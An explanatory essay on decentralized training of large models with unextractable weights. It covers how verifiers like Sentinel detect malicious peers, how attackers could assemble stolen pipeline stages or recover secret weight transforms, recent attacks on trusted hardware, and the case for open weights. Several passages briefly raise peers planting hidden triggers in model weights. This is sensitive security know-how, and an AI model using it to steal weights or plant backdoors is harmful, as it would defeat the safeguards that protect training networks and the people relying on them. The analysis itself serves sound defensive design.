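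Only the ordinary length is unchanged, but Sentinel uses the normalised version. The change to zero is extreme because each list has only two numbers, and with thousands it would probably be much smaller. The sliced Wasserstein distance should still work if the verifier applies it to the token vectors, because it averages over lines in random directions, and a rotation leaves those directions just as random. With only a few lines, its value would vary somewhat.

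Losing the sum of absolute differences matters because it was the most useful single measure in Dolatabadi and colleagues' tests. The verifier could recalibrate the thresholds after each transform, but Sentinel sets them from the past 100 steps, so with a transform every 100 steps they would never stabilize. Spacing the transforms 1,000 steps apart would help, but newcomers would then have to wait 2,000 steps (two periods), which would take 32 hours at Pluralis-8B's pace.

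A verifier that knows every transform can avoid all this by converting new activations back to the original coordinates, so that all four measures work as before. But the verifier then also holds everything an attacker needs to make stolen stages fit together. In SWARM, each trainer node handles traffic at every boundary, so one compromised trainer would be enough. Giving each boundary its own verifier would limit what a single compromise exposes.

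Keeping the transforms secret also requires monitoring. If the same activation passes a boundary before and after several transforms, an attacker can use the two versions to solve for the bridge matrix. An attacker in an earlier stage could force this by sending the same false activation both times. Long and colleagues expect the network to detect this by comparing activations with those from previous periods and from other replicas. The first comparison has the problem described above, and Dolatabadi and colleagues found that comparing replicas without any history flagged nearly everyone.

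### The two defences assume different attackers

Long and colleagues estimate the chance that an attacker ever collects a matching set of S stages as roughly

(T − 2) × (3pR)^S.

T is now the number of periods between transforms, p is the attacker's share of all machines and R is the number of replicas per stage. An attacker who knows the transforms between consecutive periods can combine pieces from three periods in a row. The attacker then has 3R chances to hold a given stage, each with probability p, and has to succeed at all S stages. There are T − 2 runs of three consecutive periods.

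The researchers consider the risk small when 3pR is below about 0.2. At 0.2, with 16 stages and 10,000 periods, the formula puts the chance of extraction at about one in 15 million. With seven stages, the chance is 13%. Fewer, larger stages therefore make extraction easier, though they help preserve an honest majority. With eight replicas per stage, 3pR is 0.2 when an attacker controls 0.8% of the machines, or about one in 120.

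Dolatabadi and colleagues tested Sentinel with 25–37.5% of the peers in each middle stage malicious. They describe these shares as a worst case, in line with other research on dishonest participants, not a forecast. But with eight replicas and a 25% share, 3pR is 6 and the formula gives no protection. In their main tests, the malicious peers together held all 13 middle stages at once, so if they had pooled their weights, they would have lacked only the first layer and the last two. Long and colleagues mention that an attacker could freeze the stolen layers and train the missing ones, but they don't measure the resources this would require.

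Adding replicas strengthens one defence and weakens the other. The table assumes 16 stages, a single random assignment and a 10% chance that each machine belongs to the attacker.

| Replicas per stage | Some stage lacks an honest majority | Attacker has a machine in every stage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| 32 | about 1 in 5 million | 57% |

An attacker needs half of a stage's replicas to outvote the honest ones, but only one machine in the stage to copy its weights. If honest volunteers join while the attacker's number of machines stays fixed, the attacker's share of machines, p, falls as the number of replicas per stage, R, rises, and adding replicas no longer makes extraction easier. But an attacker who is paid for training can keep adding machines as well.

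### Ways to check without spreading the weights

The simplest option is to confine each auditor to one stage for the whole run. A 16-stage model then needs at least 16 auditors, and the network has to make sure that nobody owns more than one of them. The auditors could still assemble the model if they all cooperated, but a group of replicas with one from each stage could already do the same.

Replicas of a stage can also check one another without exposing new weights, because they already hold the same ones. A trainer sends the same passage to two replicas that sit between the same two transforms. Both outputs are in the same coordinates, so nobody needs to know T to compare them. Checking 5% of passages this way would add about 5% to the computation. Replicas' weights can still drift apart, and replicas can still collude. Of the methods available in December 2026, this looks the most practical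 for a network that must keep its weights private.

In theory, trusted hardware would allow stages to be checked while keeping the weights private. The peer's machine would run its stage in protected memory that even the owner can't read, and the chip would sign an attestation report identifying the software it is running. This would remove the need to rerun the work and prevent anyone from copying the weights. But most volunteers with gaming cards don't own the server processors that offer these protections, and the protections had a poor record in 2026.

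In July, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The team found that an attacker could divert a connection from a machine that had passed attestation to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) showed that brief physical access to a server can undermine protected machines on both Intel and AMD processors. On Intel processors, the attacker can also forge attestation reports. A cloud provider can guard its server rooms against such an attack, but a volunteer has unlimited physical access to their own machine.

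Two more attacks followed in November. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), both let whoever controls an AMD server read data inside its protected virtual machines. Mior can also change that data and fake the attestation. *Mior* (2026), the research team's page, describes it as a software-only attack. AMD planned to send server makers the platform firmware fixes for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. A network could refuse machines without the fixes, but it would have to rely on attestation to identify them.

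Even when the hardware works, operators can misuse it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two breaches at companies that run models for customers on trusted hardware. Phala had left the breached server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the attacker exploited a flaw in software running inside the protected area. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services.

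Trusted hardware is still worth using as an extra layer of protection, particularly for machines in professional data centres. It would stop a casual cheat from copying the weights or altering the software. A network shouldn't rely on it alone when the attacker owns the machine and the model is valuable enough to justify the effort of an attack.

Cryptographic proofs would also keep the weights private, without relying on a chip manufacturer. The proofs Long wanted would take little compute to produce and be much smaller than the gradients they accompany, but existing ones are far too slow for training. Transforming the weights would add more work, since the peer would also have to prove that each new set is a correct transformation of the last.

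### Publishing the weights instead

If the weights are public, the conflict disappears. Auditors can rotate through the stages, peers can keep their old snapshots, and Sentinel's moving average stays in the same coordinates. Outsiders can also examine the finished model, which matters if a peer may have planted a hidden behaviour. Long and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot inspect or disable the weights of an unextractable model, and that this hinders safety evaluations. They suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behaviour instead.

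Long argues in *A Third Path* that keeping the full weights hidden is a single compromise, and that the process would still be easier to audit than that of a model whose owner releases only the final weights. This is reasonable for the code and training text, since the network could publish both. It is less convincing for a planted trigger, which could be in the weights without leaving any sign in the code or text.

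The main argument against open weights is financial. Long wrote in 2024 that giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train "is unsustainable and will not continue". Volunteers are also unlikely to supply enough computing power. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 billion billion operations per second) in 2020. The 350,000 H100 cards that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 could reach about 350 exaFLOPS. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what those cards would use.

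Bitcoin shows that payment can attract a huge amount of hardware, but it is a less encouraging example for training because anyone can verify a Bitcoin miner's result almost instantly, and no such check exists for a pipeline stage. Payment also doesn't always require secret weights. IOTA pays its miners in tokens even though its validators copy their weights.

The prediction that free releases would end has not come true so far. Bommasani, Nrusimha and colleagues write that frontier models with open weights are steadily becoming more powerful and more widely used. Public funding might also produce open models. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public machines, though models trained on such machines may not have their weights released.

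An October 2026 report by the Decentralization Research Center, based on 36 interviews, found that alternatives to concentrated AI don't depend on matching the most advanced models. It also found that training at the largest scale remains concentrated, which supports Long's point that such runs need a lot of money.

Hidden weights can bring in that money only if customers prefer the network's model to the free ones. If the model is no better than the best open-weight model, its operator gains little from secrecy and would do better to publish the weights, which would make every stage easy to check.
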